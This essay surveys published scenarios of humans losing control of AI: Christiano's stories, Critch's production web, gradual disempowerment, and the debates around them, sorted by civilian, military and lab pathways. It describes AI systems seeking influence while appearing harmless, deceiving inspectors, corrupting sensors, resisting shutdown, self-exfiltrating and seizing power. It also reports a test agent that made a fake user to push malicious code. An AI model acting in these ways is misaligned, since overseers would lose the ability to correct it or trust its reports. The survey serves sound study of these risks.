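# Civilian and military pathways in published scenarios of losing control of AI

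## What does losing control of AI mean, and where could it happen?

Loss of control of AI is a state in which people can no longer correct, stop or redirect AI systems that shape what happens to them. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener raised this worry in the early decades of computing. Since nobody has seen a society lose control of AI, much of the thinking about it takes the form of scenarios, which are written, step-by-step stories of how the future could go. Some authors present their scenarios as forecasts and others only as illustrations. Experts disagree widely about how likely these outcomes are. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes the views of researchers who find human extinction plausible and of others who think AI will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring would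 catch dangerous behaviour in time.

The scenarios also differ on where people lose control. In some, the decisive steps happen in offices, markets and ministries. In others, they happen in armies, or inside an AI company before the public has seen the system. The setting affects which policies would help. For example, a treaty on autonomous weapons would do little for a government that can no longer run its tax office without AI, nor would a law protecting office jobs do much about a model that copies itself out of a laboratory.

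### The basic terms

Definitions of loss of control differ mostly over whether the loss has to last. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves the term for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The definition in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets no such condition. As quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), it covers humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research (2025) compared these and other definitions in *The Loss of Control Playbook* and found no consensus.

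*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This definition is broad enough that it would cover a company whose payroll program was written by someone who left years ago. Nobody on the staff can change the program, and switching it off would leave everyone unpaid, so the company changes its holiday rules to fit what the program can do. The company has lost some control, even though the program has no aims of its own. On this definition, people can lose control without any AI gaining it, for instance when fake AI-generated evidence swamps a court. The statement "we have lost control" is also incomplete unless it specifies who has lost it and at what level, since the company with the payroll program still decides what to sell.

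Their definition of losing control is broader than most scenarios require. A court overwhelmed by AI tools could in principle still get those tools banned, whereas the scenarios concern systems that people can no longer correct or stop.

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims that differ from those its developers or users intended. Suppose a call centre wants to help customers quickly, so it rewards its AI agent for short calls, and the agent learns to cut off customers with complicated problems. Misalignment can also arise when the reward is well chosen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Misalignment makes loss of control more likely but isn't strictly required, since the payroll program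 does exactly what its author told it to do.

Delegation means giving an AI system authority to act or decide, rather than using it only for advice or drafting. For example, a tenant delegates to a chatbot by letting it send the landlord a letter about the rent, answer the replies and agree on a figure, but not by asking it to draft the letter. How much this matters depends on the setting. Narrow permissions over a power grid are more worrying than broad permissions over a shopping list. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identifies three relevant features of the setting: how critical the surrounding systems are, what channels the AI can use to affect the world, and which actions it has permission to take.

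Coercive power is the ability to compel people by force, which armies, police and those who command them hold today. If a tenant stops paying rent, the landlord can send letters, but the tenant can ignore them until a court officer arrives with the police. An AI system would hold some coercive power if it commanded the people or machines that carry out the eviction, but not if it only wrote the eviction notice.

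### Three pathways

On the civilian pathway, people lose control because AI does the work and makes the decisions of firms, markets, media and public administration. Paul Christiano's 2019 post "What failure looks like" is the usual reference. In 2025, Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued for a later version, gradual disempowerment, in which human influence over the economy, culture and the state shrinks slowly as AI replaces human participation, without any plot by AI systems. Sources disagree on whether this counts as loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* labels it "passive" and restricts its loss-of-control chapter to "active" scenarios, in which AI systems undermine oversight. Stix and colleagues exclude human disempowerment as too uncertain for their method. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) lists it as a form of accidental loss of control, and *Signals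 in the Noise* (2026) allows for a loss that accumulates through drift and dependency. The broader definition seems better here, because excluding the slow cases would decide the comparison between the pathways by definition.

In the military pathway, governments hand weapons, command functions and arms production to AI, usually because they fear that a rival state will do so first. Readers tend to place AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, in this category because a race between the United States and China drives much of its plot and the American government deploys AI throughout its military.

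The lab-internal pathway is the shortest of the three. An AI company loses control of its own system, before or apart from any wide deployment. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is representative. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025), which critically re-examines such claims, groups that book with AI 2027 because both depend on the same chain of events: AI that improves itself at accelerating speed, then AI far beyond human ability, then lethal misalignment. The same scenario can therefore reasonably be read as either a military story or a lab story.

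### Four questions to ask of a scenario

Both readers can be right because a scenario has several turning points, which needn't occur in the same place. Four questions pull them apart:

- (a) Where does the failure begin?
- (b) Where does the point of no return lie, that is, the moment after which people could no longer regain control even if they all wanted to?
- (c) Where does coercive power change hands?
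- (d) What pressure drives the handover?

In an invented example, a haulage firm buys an AI system to plan its routes and scores it on parcels delivered on time per euro spent. The system scores best when human dispatchers leave its plans alone, and after a year of training on that score, it releases them too late for dispatchers to change. The firm's figures look excellent, and competitors buy the same system to match its prices. Supermarkets and hospital suppliers then do the same, and the dispatchers find other work. Ten years later, the trucks have no cabs and the warehouses have no aisles wide enough to walk down. If the system were switched off, a city would run out of food long before anyone could rebuild the trucks or warehouses for people to use.

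An army adopts the haulage software late, licensing it to move fuel and ammunition because a neighbouring state has automated its own supply lines. A few years later, the army lets the software direct the armed drones that guard its convoys, because human crews react too slowly.

In this scenario, the failure begins in a haulage office, and the point of no return lies in the civilian food supply. Coercive power changes hands years later, in the army. The pressure is price competition at first and fear of a neighbour later. Whether the scenario is civilian or military therefore depends on which part of it one considers. If the system had picked up its habit at the AI company that built it, before the haulage firm bought it, the failure would begin in a lab, but the rest would be unchanged.

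The remedies also differ. A ban on AI control of armed drones would have kept coercive power under human control, but it would not have restored control of the food supply. A rule requiring haulage firms to keep enough dispatchers to work without the system might have done so, but arms-control negotiators would not have thought to propose it.

The questions don't always have clear answers, because some scenarios never mention police or soldiers and others describe a gradual slide with no single decisive moment. The phrase "even if they all wanted to" is also important in the definition of the point of no return. One of the accidental failures in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* is a society that has grown dependent on AI and can't collectively decide to shut it off. If that society would regain control once it agreed to do so, it hasn't yet passed the point of no return. Pressures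 other than competition can also lead to loss of control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) allows for loss of control through deliberate human decisions to release highly agentic systems, which plan and act largely on their own. Someone might do this out of malice or a belief that AI ought to be free.

### How earlier reviewers sorted the stories

Clarke and Martin (2021), in *Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios*, compared seven prominent stories and found that three variables were enough to tell them apart: whether AI abilities jump suddenly or grow in line with past progress, whether one AI system takes over or many do, and what misaligned goals the systems pursue. They add a longer list of secondary variables. Two of these, competitive pressure and the mechanism that makes a takeover irreversible, match the questions above about pressure and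 the point of no return. They could find no discrete point of irreversibility in the first half of Christiano's post. Neither list includes sector, which comes up only incidentally. In their summary of Christiano's first story, AI systems take on law enforcement, the running of companies, manufacturing and logistics, but they don't note that law enforcement, unlike the rest, carries coercive power.

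A survey breakdown in the comments beneath their post has a related gap, with no obvious category for a story in which AI takes over through a war. The survey asked AI safety and governance researchers to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to say how likely each scenario was to be the cause. On average, they gave about half of the probability to three of the takeover stories and 26% to war and misuse, which the breakdown does not count as takeover.

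Kenton, Shah and colleagues (2022) at the AI company DeepMind used a more technical classification. *Threat Model Literature Review* covers ten threat models, which are accounts of how misaligned AI could lead to existential catastrophe. Its companion post, *Clarifying AI X-risk*, groups them by technical cause and by the path to disaster. One possible cause is specification gaming, where the training process rewards the wrong behaviour, as in the call centre. Another is goal misgeneralization, where a system competently pursues the wrong goal once circumstances change, as the coin-collecting agent did. The path runs either through a misaligned system that seeks power, because power helps with almost any goal, or through complicated interactions between many systems that society depends on and can't easily stop. Eight of the ten accounts end in power-seeking. The other two are Christiano's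 first story and Andrew Critch's "Production Web", about automated companies that trade mainly with one another.

This scheme leaves out sector more or less by design. The team concentrated on writings in which the main source of risk is technical, rather than poor human decisions about how to use AI. That's reasonable given their aim of choosing better research projects, because a fault in training is the same whether the system later runs a warehouse or a military brigade. But choosing where to use the system is itself a human decision about use, and it affects how easily people could regain control of the system and whether it comes with weapons.

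Later schemes don't sort scenarios by sector either. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Centre for Future Generations, classifies five scenarios by the speed of AI progress and how concentrated its development is. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) separates a direct catastrophe triggered by a superintelligent system from a build-up of smaller disruptions that ends in collapse. Stix and colleagues plot twelve scenarios by severity and by how hard the harm would be to interrupt. They come closest to a division by sector, because their examples of high-stakes settings are critical national infrastructure, the military and AI research, which nearly match the list of pathways. However, they use those settings to decide where developers and governments should take precautions, not to sort the scenarios.

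Kenton and colleagues raise the question once, as an objection to the second half of Christiano's post, in which AI systems seek influence and people eventually can't get rid of them. They ask why people wouldn't regulate some important strategic infrastructure, for example by requiring that military decision-makers be human, which might leave a physical defence against a hostile robot takeover. They also object that Christiano isn't very specific about which systems society has automated by then, which makes it hard to judge how likely the final collapse is.

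## How is control lost in "What failure looks like" and the stories that followed it?

Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped develop the method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, argues in *What failure looks like* (2019) that failure would probably look more ordinary than the usual picture of an AI catastrophe. In that picture, a powerful, malicious system surprises its creators and quickly overpowers everyone else. In Christiano's account, firms and governments put AI to work across society well before anything goes badly wrong. He assumes that developers haven't solved intent alignment, which means getting an AI system to try to do what its operators want. The post has two parts, one about goals that are easy to measure and one about systems that seek influence.

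### Goals that are easy to measure

Trial and error works well when results can be measured quickly. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. It doesn't help someone who wants Bob to work out whether Alice deserves the vote, because there is no quick way to measure how well Bob judged. Christiano gives other pairs, such as reducing reported crime and preventing crime, or raising people's stated satisfaction with life and helping them live well. Machine learning can search through far more strategies than people can, but it needs a score to guide the search, so it widens the gap between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not.

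Institutions that rely on such systems then gradually come to optimize for their scores. Companies pursue profit, which eventually comes mostly from manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft. Police forces reduce complaints by suppressing them and by hiding their own failures. Investors still own the companies and sometimes try to use their profits to change the world, but their advisers manipulate them into thinking they have succeeded.

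People notice some of this and try to correct it. Suppose a city finds that recorded burglaries fell because the police stopped recording them, so it adds a household survey. That helps until the system finds ways to improve the survey results too. Christiano expects such repairs to work for a while. But as society gets more complicated, people can no longer design the next repair by reasoning, so they leave that to trial and error as well, which again needs a score. Eventually, millions of systems pursuing simple goals together resist large attempts at reform.

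There may be no moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. People do get richer for a while, and an informed observer could argue that the situation is no worse than ordinary corporate lobbying. Some states may slow down sharply, but they quickly fall behind economically and militarily. So fear of a rival's army is one reason for not stopping, even in this story about offices and markets.

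### Systems that seek influence

The second part of the post describes how training might accidentally produce a system that seeks influence. Training tries out huge numbers of policies, or ways of behaving, and keeps those that score well. A policy aimed at gaining influence would also score well, because scoring well gets a system deployed and trusted.

Christiano didn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. One reason for worry is that influence helps with a wide variety of goals, while the intended goal is a narrow target. But training changes systems gradually, so a system might learn to do roughly the right thing before it is sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. He found it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default, and possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers tried hard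 to prevent it.

Once AI systems have begun to seek influence, that behavior is hard to remove. If people give more responsibility to systems that seem honest, seeming honest becomes the best way to gain influence. Inspectors can catch a system only while they understand something that it doesn't. When AI can outthink people, other AI systems have to do the inspecting, and their training may have made them seek influence too.

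At first, influence-seeking systems make themselves useful and look harmless. Occasionally one fails openly, as when an automated company takes its investors' money and disappears, or a law enforcement system seizes resources to avoid being shut down. Most people understand the danger in general terms, but they can't tell how large it is, and the remedies are expensive. If they handle the small failures well, they may never see a medium-sized one that would persuade them to do more.

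Eventually society reaches a point where it couldn't recover if many automated systems failed together. The influence-seeking systems then have more to gain from preparing for the aftermath than from cooperating. Christiano expects the collapse to come when society is especially vulnerable, such as during "a conflict between states, a natural disaster, a serious cyberattack". A few systems misbehave in response to the shock. The disturbance pushes others into conditions that their training didn't cover, and frightened people make matters worse. Afterwards the influence-seeking systems are still there, and people probably can't get rid of them.

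War is therefore only one of several possible triggers, and an earthquake might be another. The shock matters because society already depends on machines too heavily to do without them, and that dependence builds up during peacetime. Christiano also describes a quieter ending in which police forces, bureaucracies and armies automate until military leaders give an order and find it ignored. That ending does involve the armed forces, and in the comments beneath *What failure looks like* he agreed with the researcher Carl Shulman that robot armies are an important aspect of its second part.

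In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, a talk to other researchers, Christiano uses the comparison of a coup to explain why many separate AI systems might turn on people at the same time. As long as a takeover would fail, each system does best by behaving well, since other AI systems would help people to correct it. Once a takeover could succeed, joining in becomes attractive to every system with the same flaw, and each one that joins makes it safer for the next. A hot war could be enough to let a takeover succeed, because bad behaviour would be harder to notice and stop.

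Someone in the audience asked whether AI might first take over in a single place, such as North Korea. Christiano replied that local failures could be a great source of evidence. But if developers then trained their systems to avoid such failures, the systems might learn only that small attempts fail. He was unsure whether training would teach a system to avoid bad behaviour or just to avoid getting caught. He put the chance of the outcomes in the talk at "tens of percent" and didn't call them very likely. The argument also depends on the most capable systems sharing a flaw, which is more plausible if developers train them in similar ways.

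### A world that only looks safe

Christiano's 2021 post "Another (outer) alignment failure story" has no secret influence-seekers. Its machines pursue roughly what their training rewarded, which is making things look good to people. The word "outer" in the title means that the fault lies in the reward, as it did in the call centre.

The story starts with an investment boom. AI runs factories, warehouses and construction sites, decides where to invest and designs new AI systems. Defence contractors use it to design drones, and the American military expects automated systems to manage drone battles too fast for people to follow. The government's top priority is to keep the boom going at least as fast as China's. Before long, nobody can judge a factory design or a battle plan by reading it, so people judge them by their results.

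Some early results are bad. A financial adviser puts a client's savings into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist. In a war game, the drones let the enemy take a city and corrupt the communications coming out of it so that everything looks fine. People fix all of these problems by penalising any fraud that comes to light later, adding satellites and cameras, and auditing the auditors.

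The fixes work, and for a long time the machines avoid anything that would ever show up as trouble. But machines also build the new sensors, and most factories now make parts for other automated factories. Watchdog systems raise alarms, but people can't tell the real ones from the false ones and stop paying attention. Then the system for detecting problems fails completely. Machines corrupt or destroy the sensors, seize data centres and replace the training data with images of perfect news. They stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

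Partway through the story, people still understand enough to shut everything down. They hold back because a country that stopped alone would become militarily irrelevant. A joint shutdown with China would still work, but the two countries never agree to one. No war breaks out, but military rivalry delays action until it is too late.

This story mainly adds the idea that even a fairly competent society can lose control. Christiano didn't think it was the most likely outcome. In the story, alignment is harder than he expected and society handles AI better, and he put it at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile of his expectations on such points. He suspected that a real society would be less unified, with widespread fraud and theft by AI systems much earlier. He also thought people would more likely have enough time to use AI to solve alignment. The lack of time seems to be the story's weakest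 point, because a world with so much automated research would presumably devote a lot of it to alignment.

### The production web

Shortly before that story appeared, Andrew Critch published a similar one in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). It begins with technology companies selling "management assistant" software that reads a firm's cash flows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can do almost their entire job, and firms that don't use it fall behind.

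The most automated firms negotiate fastest, so they increasingly trade with one another. Mining, construction, utility and manufacturing companies come to supply each other's needs, and this "production web" can run without input from outside firms. One company adds a version of the software that does engineering, including upgrades to the management assistant. Within a few years, software and robots replace nearly all the staff, who retire on generous terms.

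Regulators lose track of the web partly because the companies stop using banks, which are too slow for them, and so leave no records in ordinary currency. Courts can't help much, because competition law is based on harm to consumers and consumers are getting cheap goods. Even board members can't tell whether their companies are serving humanity or just appeasing it. By the time people are certain that the companies' objectives conflict with human survival, the facilities are well defended, and people depend on them too much for basic needs to shut them down. The companies gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until people can no longer survive.

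Critch then retells the story with different details but the same ending. In one version, software replaces the engineers before the managers. In another, the banks keep up by automating themselves, and countries with strict rules loosen them or lose business to countries with lax ones. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, which tends to reach the same result whoever carries out each step. An everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the rest keep going, and it may be easier to change the whole group's plan than to keep that one person away.

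Fixing or shutting down one company's AI may therefore not be enough, since competitors would carry on. Critch recommends both giving AI systems strong preferences against pushing people aside and reducing the competitive pressure. The same post includes two "flash war" stories, in which a false alarm in an attack-detection system sets off a war that kills everyone. Critch attributes these wars to countries deterring threats with threats, and they don't require any firm to outproduce another.

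Competition alone doesn't explain the loss of control in the production web story, though. A fully automated firm whose AI wanted what its shareholders wanted could join the same trades, produce as cheaply as its rivals and spend its earnings on protecting the shareholders' drinking water. Critch's companies don't do this because their real objectives are opaque numbers, which training tuned for productive business in the early days of the software. Misalignment therefore explains part of what Critch attributes to competition.

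The version with automated banks also shows that it can be hard to say when control is lost. Some people ask their governments to shut the web down, but doing so would mean civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them. If humanity united, it might still win at that stage, so the point of no return may come later.

### What the stories take for granted

The stories share four assumptions, and they are less convincing if any of these fails:

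- AI improves without a sudden jump, so there is time to deploy it widely. Gradual needn't mean slow. Critch has a fast version in which trading software starts covering the Earth with factories early in its second year. Christiano guessed in 2021 that the change from a slightly strange world to an unrecognisable one would take between 3 and 30 years, and set his own story near the short end.
- Many AI systems are active at once, and no single one is far ahead of the others.
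- Firms and governments come to rely on these systems for things they can't do without. If they kept enough people and older equipment to manage alone, a linked failure would be a disaster but they could recover from it. Christiano notes that keeping this ability might itself be very expensive.
- The systems are aligned well enough to be useful and to pass inspection. If they behaved badly from the start, nobody would put them in charge of a power station.

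The last of these makes the stories hard to test. AI systems would behave well for years if alignment had worked, but in the stories they also behave well for years before the collapse. Christiano does expect some open failures along the way, so a complete absence of them would be some evidence against his story.

### Are there too many routes for one story?

The computer engineer Wei Dai objected to *What failure looks like* in a comment on the day it was posted in 2019. Dai argued that AI risk is disjunctive, meaning that disaster could come by any of several routes, so no one story is likely to cover most of the probability. In one of Dai's alternatives, AI-powered persuasion leaves everyone effectively insane. In another, AI-run companies merge because they don't have the coordination problems that people have. Some countries try to stop the mergers, but others let a single AI run their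 whole economy to gain an advantage over rivals, and that AI eventually turns on humanity. Dai also thought the stereotyped picture of a sudden takeover was still quite plausible, and worried that people might commit to the wrong values too early or that separate groups might build bad utopias.

Christiano replied that the merged economy and the sudden takeover were risk factors that compound the dangers in the post without changing its broad outline. He classed the others as separate problems that intent alignment wouldn't directly solve. He had written a "business as usual" story so that people who rejected it would have to explain why there was no risk at all. They couldn't just call war or a fast takeoff unlikely, since he saw both as exacerbating factors.

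Dai wasn't convinced by this way of sorting the cases. Mass persuasion seemed to Dai an extreme case of optimising for what can be measured, and the merging of AI companies a separate problem. Dai also worried that readers would remember one vivid story as the main thing to fear.

Christiano's reply is a good argument that peace wouldn't remove the risk, but it is less informative about where the risk is greatest. Heavy rain only aggravates the risk of road accidents, but if most fatal crashes on a road happen in the rain, its drainage is the first thing to fix. War could likewise be inessential to the 2019 story and still be present in most of the ways it might come true.

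### Christiano's warning in November 2026

On 9 November 2026, Christiano gave the first of that year's Hinton Lectures, a public series in Toronto hosted by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. He spoke of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Field (2026) reported in *'Sock puppets'* for Forbes Australia. By takeover he meant a world where AI systems make the important decisions and a person who wanted to stop them would have as little chance as someone trying to stop the US military. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him as putting the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He hoped the risk was lower, because governments might slow development.

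A week later, in an interview published by Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, Christiano put the risk of AI takeover in the coming year closer to 10% than 1%. He also gave about a one-in-three chance that AI would be much better than people at almost everything within that year, unless development slows. Christiano had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but he was speaking as a private citizen, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*.

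He was more optimistic in 2019, when he wrote in the comments that his median expectation was that people would solve intent alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe. On the podcast AXRP (2021), he said that failures of alignment might make the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation. He now sees the danger as much closer, though the 2021 figure can't be compared directly with the chance of a takeover by a certain date, because it measures the expected loss of the future's value.

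The setting has changed as well. *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) summarises the scenario from the interview, in which a swarm of AI agents inside a company takes control of it and copies itself out. Billions of copies then take over the internet's infrastructure and overthrow the American government. AI spreads after control is lost, whereas in the 2019 scenario it had already spread through the economy. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts that Christiano's main short-term worry is that AI now does more and more of the work of developing AI. He had already allowed for a similar setting in 2019, when he wrote that if progress were fast enough, the same basic problems would occur "within an AI lab rather than across the world".

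He gives much the same cause as before. Training rewards high scores, and a high score isn't the same as helping people. His example in Toronto was a safety test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code to a public site and created a fake user to persuade the maintainer to accept it. The agent was trying to complete its assigned task, so the case fits his 2019 warning about measurable goals better than his warning about influence-seeking.

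Rivalry between states also remains a reason not to stop AI development. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports a case that he considers especially dangerous. The United States decides that further development is unsafe, but important AI technology has already reached an adversary, which would carry on if the United States stopped. In 2019 he had said only that a state that slowed down would fall behind. By 2026 he specified that an adversary could get the technology by stealing it from poorly secured AI companies, and he wanted those companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they could prevent such theft.

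## How could people lose influence even if AI systems do what they are told?

In the stories by Christiano and Critch, AI systems pursue aims that nobody intended. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that society as a whole could drift away from what people want, and people could lose their influence over it, even if each AI system does the job its owner gave it.

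"Gradual Disempowerment" starts from the view that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well. It uses "alignment" for how far a whole system gives people what they want. Explicit alignment comes from what people do on purpose, such as voting, striking or boycotting a company. Implicit alignment comes from the fact that these systems can't run without people. For example, a mining company in a remote town might pay for a school and a clinic because the miners would otherwise leave. Once machines dig the ore, the company has no reason to keep paying, even if its managers wish the town no harm. The paper suggests that implicit alignment may matter more, and that people may overlook it because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

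### An economy that doesn't need workers

For over a century, about 60% of American GDP has gone to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. People therefore do most of the work, and their wishes drive most of the demand. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to harder ones. If AI can do those too, wages may stop being people's main source of income.

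Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push firms to replace people with AI, as in Critch's story, and they add other pressures. Firms can copy a trained AI system for the price of the computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. Employers have to pay social security contributions and follow safety rules for their staff, but face few equivalent requirements for AI. People may avoid learning a trade that machines seem likely to take over, which leaves employers with fewer skilled people to hire and more reason to automate.

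As an invented example, suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and workers receive 60 of them as wages. Over some decades, AI makes the economy twenty times as large, while the workers' share falls from 60% to 5%. Wages then total 100 units out of 2,000, so workers can buy two-thirds more than before despite their much smaller share. The authors call this relative disempowerment and warn that prosperity could hide it. If the workers' share fell to 1%, wages would total 20 units, a third of the original amount.

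Losing influence could lead to absolute disempowerment, where people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich. AI-run businesses might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and producers might stop making goods for customers who can no longer pay. Entertainment could still be cheap and plentiful. In a simplified model in the paper, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so rising pay wouldn't show that workers are safe.

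### A culture that doesn't need an audience

"Gradual Disempowerment" treats culture as a kind of evolution, in which ideas, habits and values compete to spread. Until now, they have all needed people to carry them. Recipes and currencies spread because they helped the people who used them, while a belief that ruined its believers tended to disappear along with them. This limited how harmful a belief could become. If AI systems can create ideas, pass them on and choose between them, a belief could ruin people and still spread.

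An early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in other companies' models. Sydney did little harm. It spread partly because machines can easily reproduce it.

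People could lose influence over human culture even if it didn't decline. The paper compares this with Indigenous cultures in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever but little influence in the countries around them. Failure is harder to define here than in the economy because culture shapes what people want. People whose AI companions had gradually changed their tastes might be content with the result.

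### A state that doesn't need taxpayers

Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies. Kulveit and colleagues follow the sociologist Charles Tilly in arguing that this need pushed states to become more responsive to their people. They cite rentier states, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue, as evidence of what happens without that need. A government that hardly taxes its citizens can use the oil money to keep the elite and the army loyal, and citizens take less part in politics. A government funded by taxes on AI companies' profits would be in a similar position.

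Elections might continue, but ministers would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing law means. Citizens would find it increasingly hard to follow or challenge the answers. Machines could also replace police and soldiers who might refuse an order.

Norway complicates the comparison with oil states. It was already a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so something other than the need for taxes can evidently keep a state responsive to its citizens. But Norway still needs Norwegians to run its ministries, hospitals and police, whereas AI might replace taxpayers and officials at about the same time.

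The paper gives three reasons why states would adopt AI anyway. The first is geopolitical competition. Countries that rely on people for defence, economic development or regulation might fall behind rivals that give more power to AI, and the paper lists military uses among the areas where adopting AI early brings the greatest advantage. AI could also make administration cheaper and give rulers tighter control, since an AI system that does as it's told doesn't take bribes or build up its own power base.

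The best-known civilian account of losing control includes a military cause. A finance ministry might hand its planning to AI because a neighbouring country's economy, and therefore its army, is growing faster. Although no weapon would be involved, a treaty that eased the rivalry might do more to keep people in that ministry than any rule about office work. The account also describes this difficulty with its own remedies. If only some countries limit AI to protect their citizens' influence, the strongest economies may be those where people have the least say.

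### How trouble in one system spreads

Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one of these systems to correct another can weaken people's influence elsewhere. If AI pushed people out of the economy, for instance, voters could make the state share out the profits. But citizens who used to fund the government would then depend on its payments, which would give it leverage over them and take away theirs. Protecting people from AI-made propaganda carries a similar risk, because a state with the power to decide what counts as acceptable speech can use that power for its own ends.

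One system can also influence another in harmful ways. For decades, the tobacco industry used its profits to shape laws and public attitudes, and AI companies already have reason to lobby against rules that would reduce their profits. In all three systems, people gain by replacing other people with AI, so people could lose influence without anyone planning it.

In a detailed critique of the paper, the researcher Tom Davidson asked why the three systems wouldn't keep each other healthy, since they start out healthy. Links between systems can carry good influences as easily as bad ones, so the paper's argument depends mostly on the shared incentive to replace people. If that incentive is strong everywhere, no system stays healthy enough to correct the others.

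The paper says the loss of influence could become effectively irreversible, but leaves the thresholds beyond which people couldn't recover it as a question for research. It also says that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. It proposes taxing AI revenues, requiring human oversight of critical decisions and limiting what AI systems may own, but predicts that such measures will serve mostly as stopgaps, because firms will try harder to get around a rule the more profit it costs them.

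### Does the argument work without misalignment?

Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* tests the argument thoroughly, though it consists of rough notes from a couple of days' work. He thinks the most convincing versions of the argument either require misaligned AI or end with a few people holding power. He accepts that all of humanity could lose power even if AI were aligned, but guesses that this is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

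Davidson's economic objection is that people would still own the machines. In the invented economy above, workers get only 100 units out of 2,000, but the other 1,900 go to the owners of capital, who are people by default. They could have AI systems invest the money for them. If AI systems earned wages of their own, competition between copies would push those wages down towards the cost of running the systems, and governments could tax whatever was left. Davidson expects wealth to become far more concentrated, because most people might own very little, but some people would still be in charge.

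He makes the same point about politics. The leading governments and AI companies are run by a few dozen people, few enough to make a deal. If alignment works, each could have a truthful AI adviser, far cleverer than any human, that would warn them if they were about to lose power. For everyone else, he thinks an AI representing each person's political interests could fix many oversight problems. A gradual loss of influence would also be slow enough for people to watch and respond, whereas a sudden takeover might leave them no time.

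Kulveit, David Krueger and David Duvenaud, who helped write the paper, replied in the comments. Kulveit's main question was whom a government's AI systems would obey. If they serve the American government as an institution, officials may end up approving whatever the systems propose. If they serve the president personally, the country has moved from a republic towards a dictatorship. Holding an office also doesn't guarantee power. British officials still collect customs duties in the King's name, as they did centuries ago, but the King no longer has much say in the rates or in how the money is spent.

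Another commenter objected that British kings didn't lose their power quietly. Charles I was beheaded, Parliament's supporters overthrew James II, and later kings gave way partly because they knew this history. On that reading, the example looks more like a violent takeover followed by some peaceful surrenders. Davidson asked why officials wouldn't see the change coming and adjust the AI's goals. Kulveit's argument seems strongest for large bureaucracies, which people designed so that no single official could rewrite the rules and abuse them.

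Kulveit also doubted that owning shares would protect people, since property is only as safe as the state that enforces it. Davidson replied that this is already true. Duvenaud answered that workers who lose their savings can earn more, but a pensioner who loses a pension might starve. He added that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. This is out of date for Anthropic, which went public in November 2026 (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Another commenter pointed out that such restrictions apply to AI systems at least as much as to people, so they mostly help well-placed investors. This supports Davidson's prediction of concentrated wealth more than the idea that everyone loses out.

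Davidson expected people to keep control of culture as long as they had the money, because producers would have to please them. He also thought that people manipulated by AI would visibly do badly, so others would avoid copying them. Kulveit replied that culture largely creates the preferences that customers act on. Anonymous accounts with almost no money already influence what some of the richest people in the world believe.

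Krueger explained why a small elite might fail to save itself. There may be no obviously right way to divide the gains from cooperation. A leader might also knowingly accept a bargain in which he is rich and powerful for a hundred years, after which his AI does as it pleases. If enough leaders accept, the rest have to do the same or lose out in the meantime. Davidson thought this story involved misalignment, because otherwise the leader could leave everything to an AI that represented him. Krueger disagreed, saying that competition can force people to sacrifice long-term interests for short-term ones. But he then said his real worry was that safe AI might perform much worse than unsafe AI, so that competitors would choose unsafe AI even though they knew how to build safe AI.

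Much of the dispute seems to be about what "aligned" means. Kulveit calls a system aligned if, roughly, it does what its developer wants and approves of, and handles conflicts between those wants without doing anything terrible. He thinks people could lose their influence even with such systems, but he concedes that the argument would fail if "aligned" meant carrying out what humanity would want after careful reflection. An AI that runs a company exactly as its board wishes would meet his weaker definition, and it could still lobby to abolish a tax that pays people's pensions.

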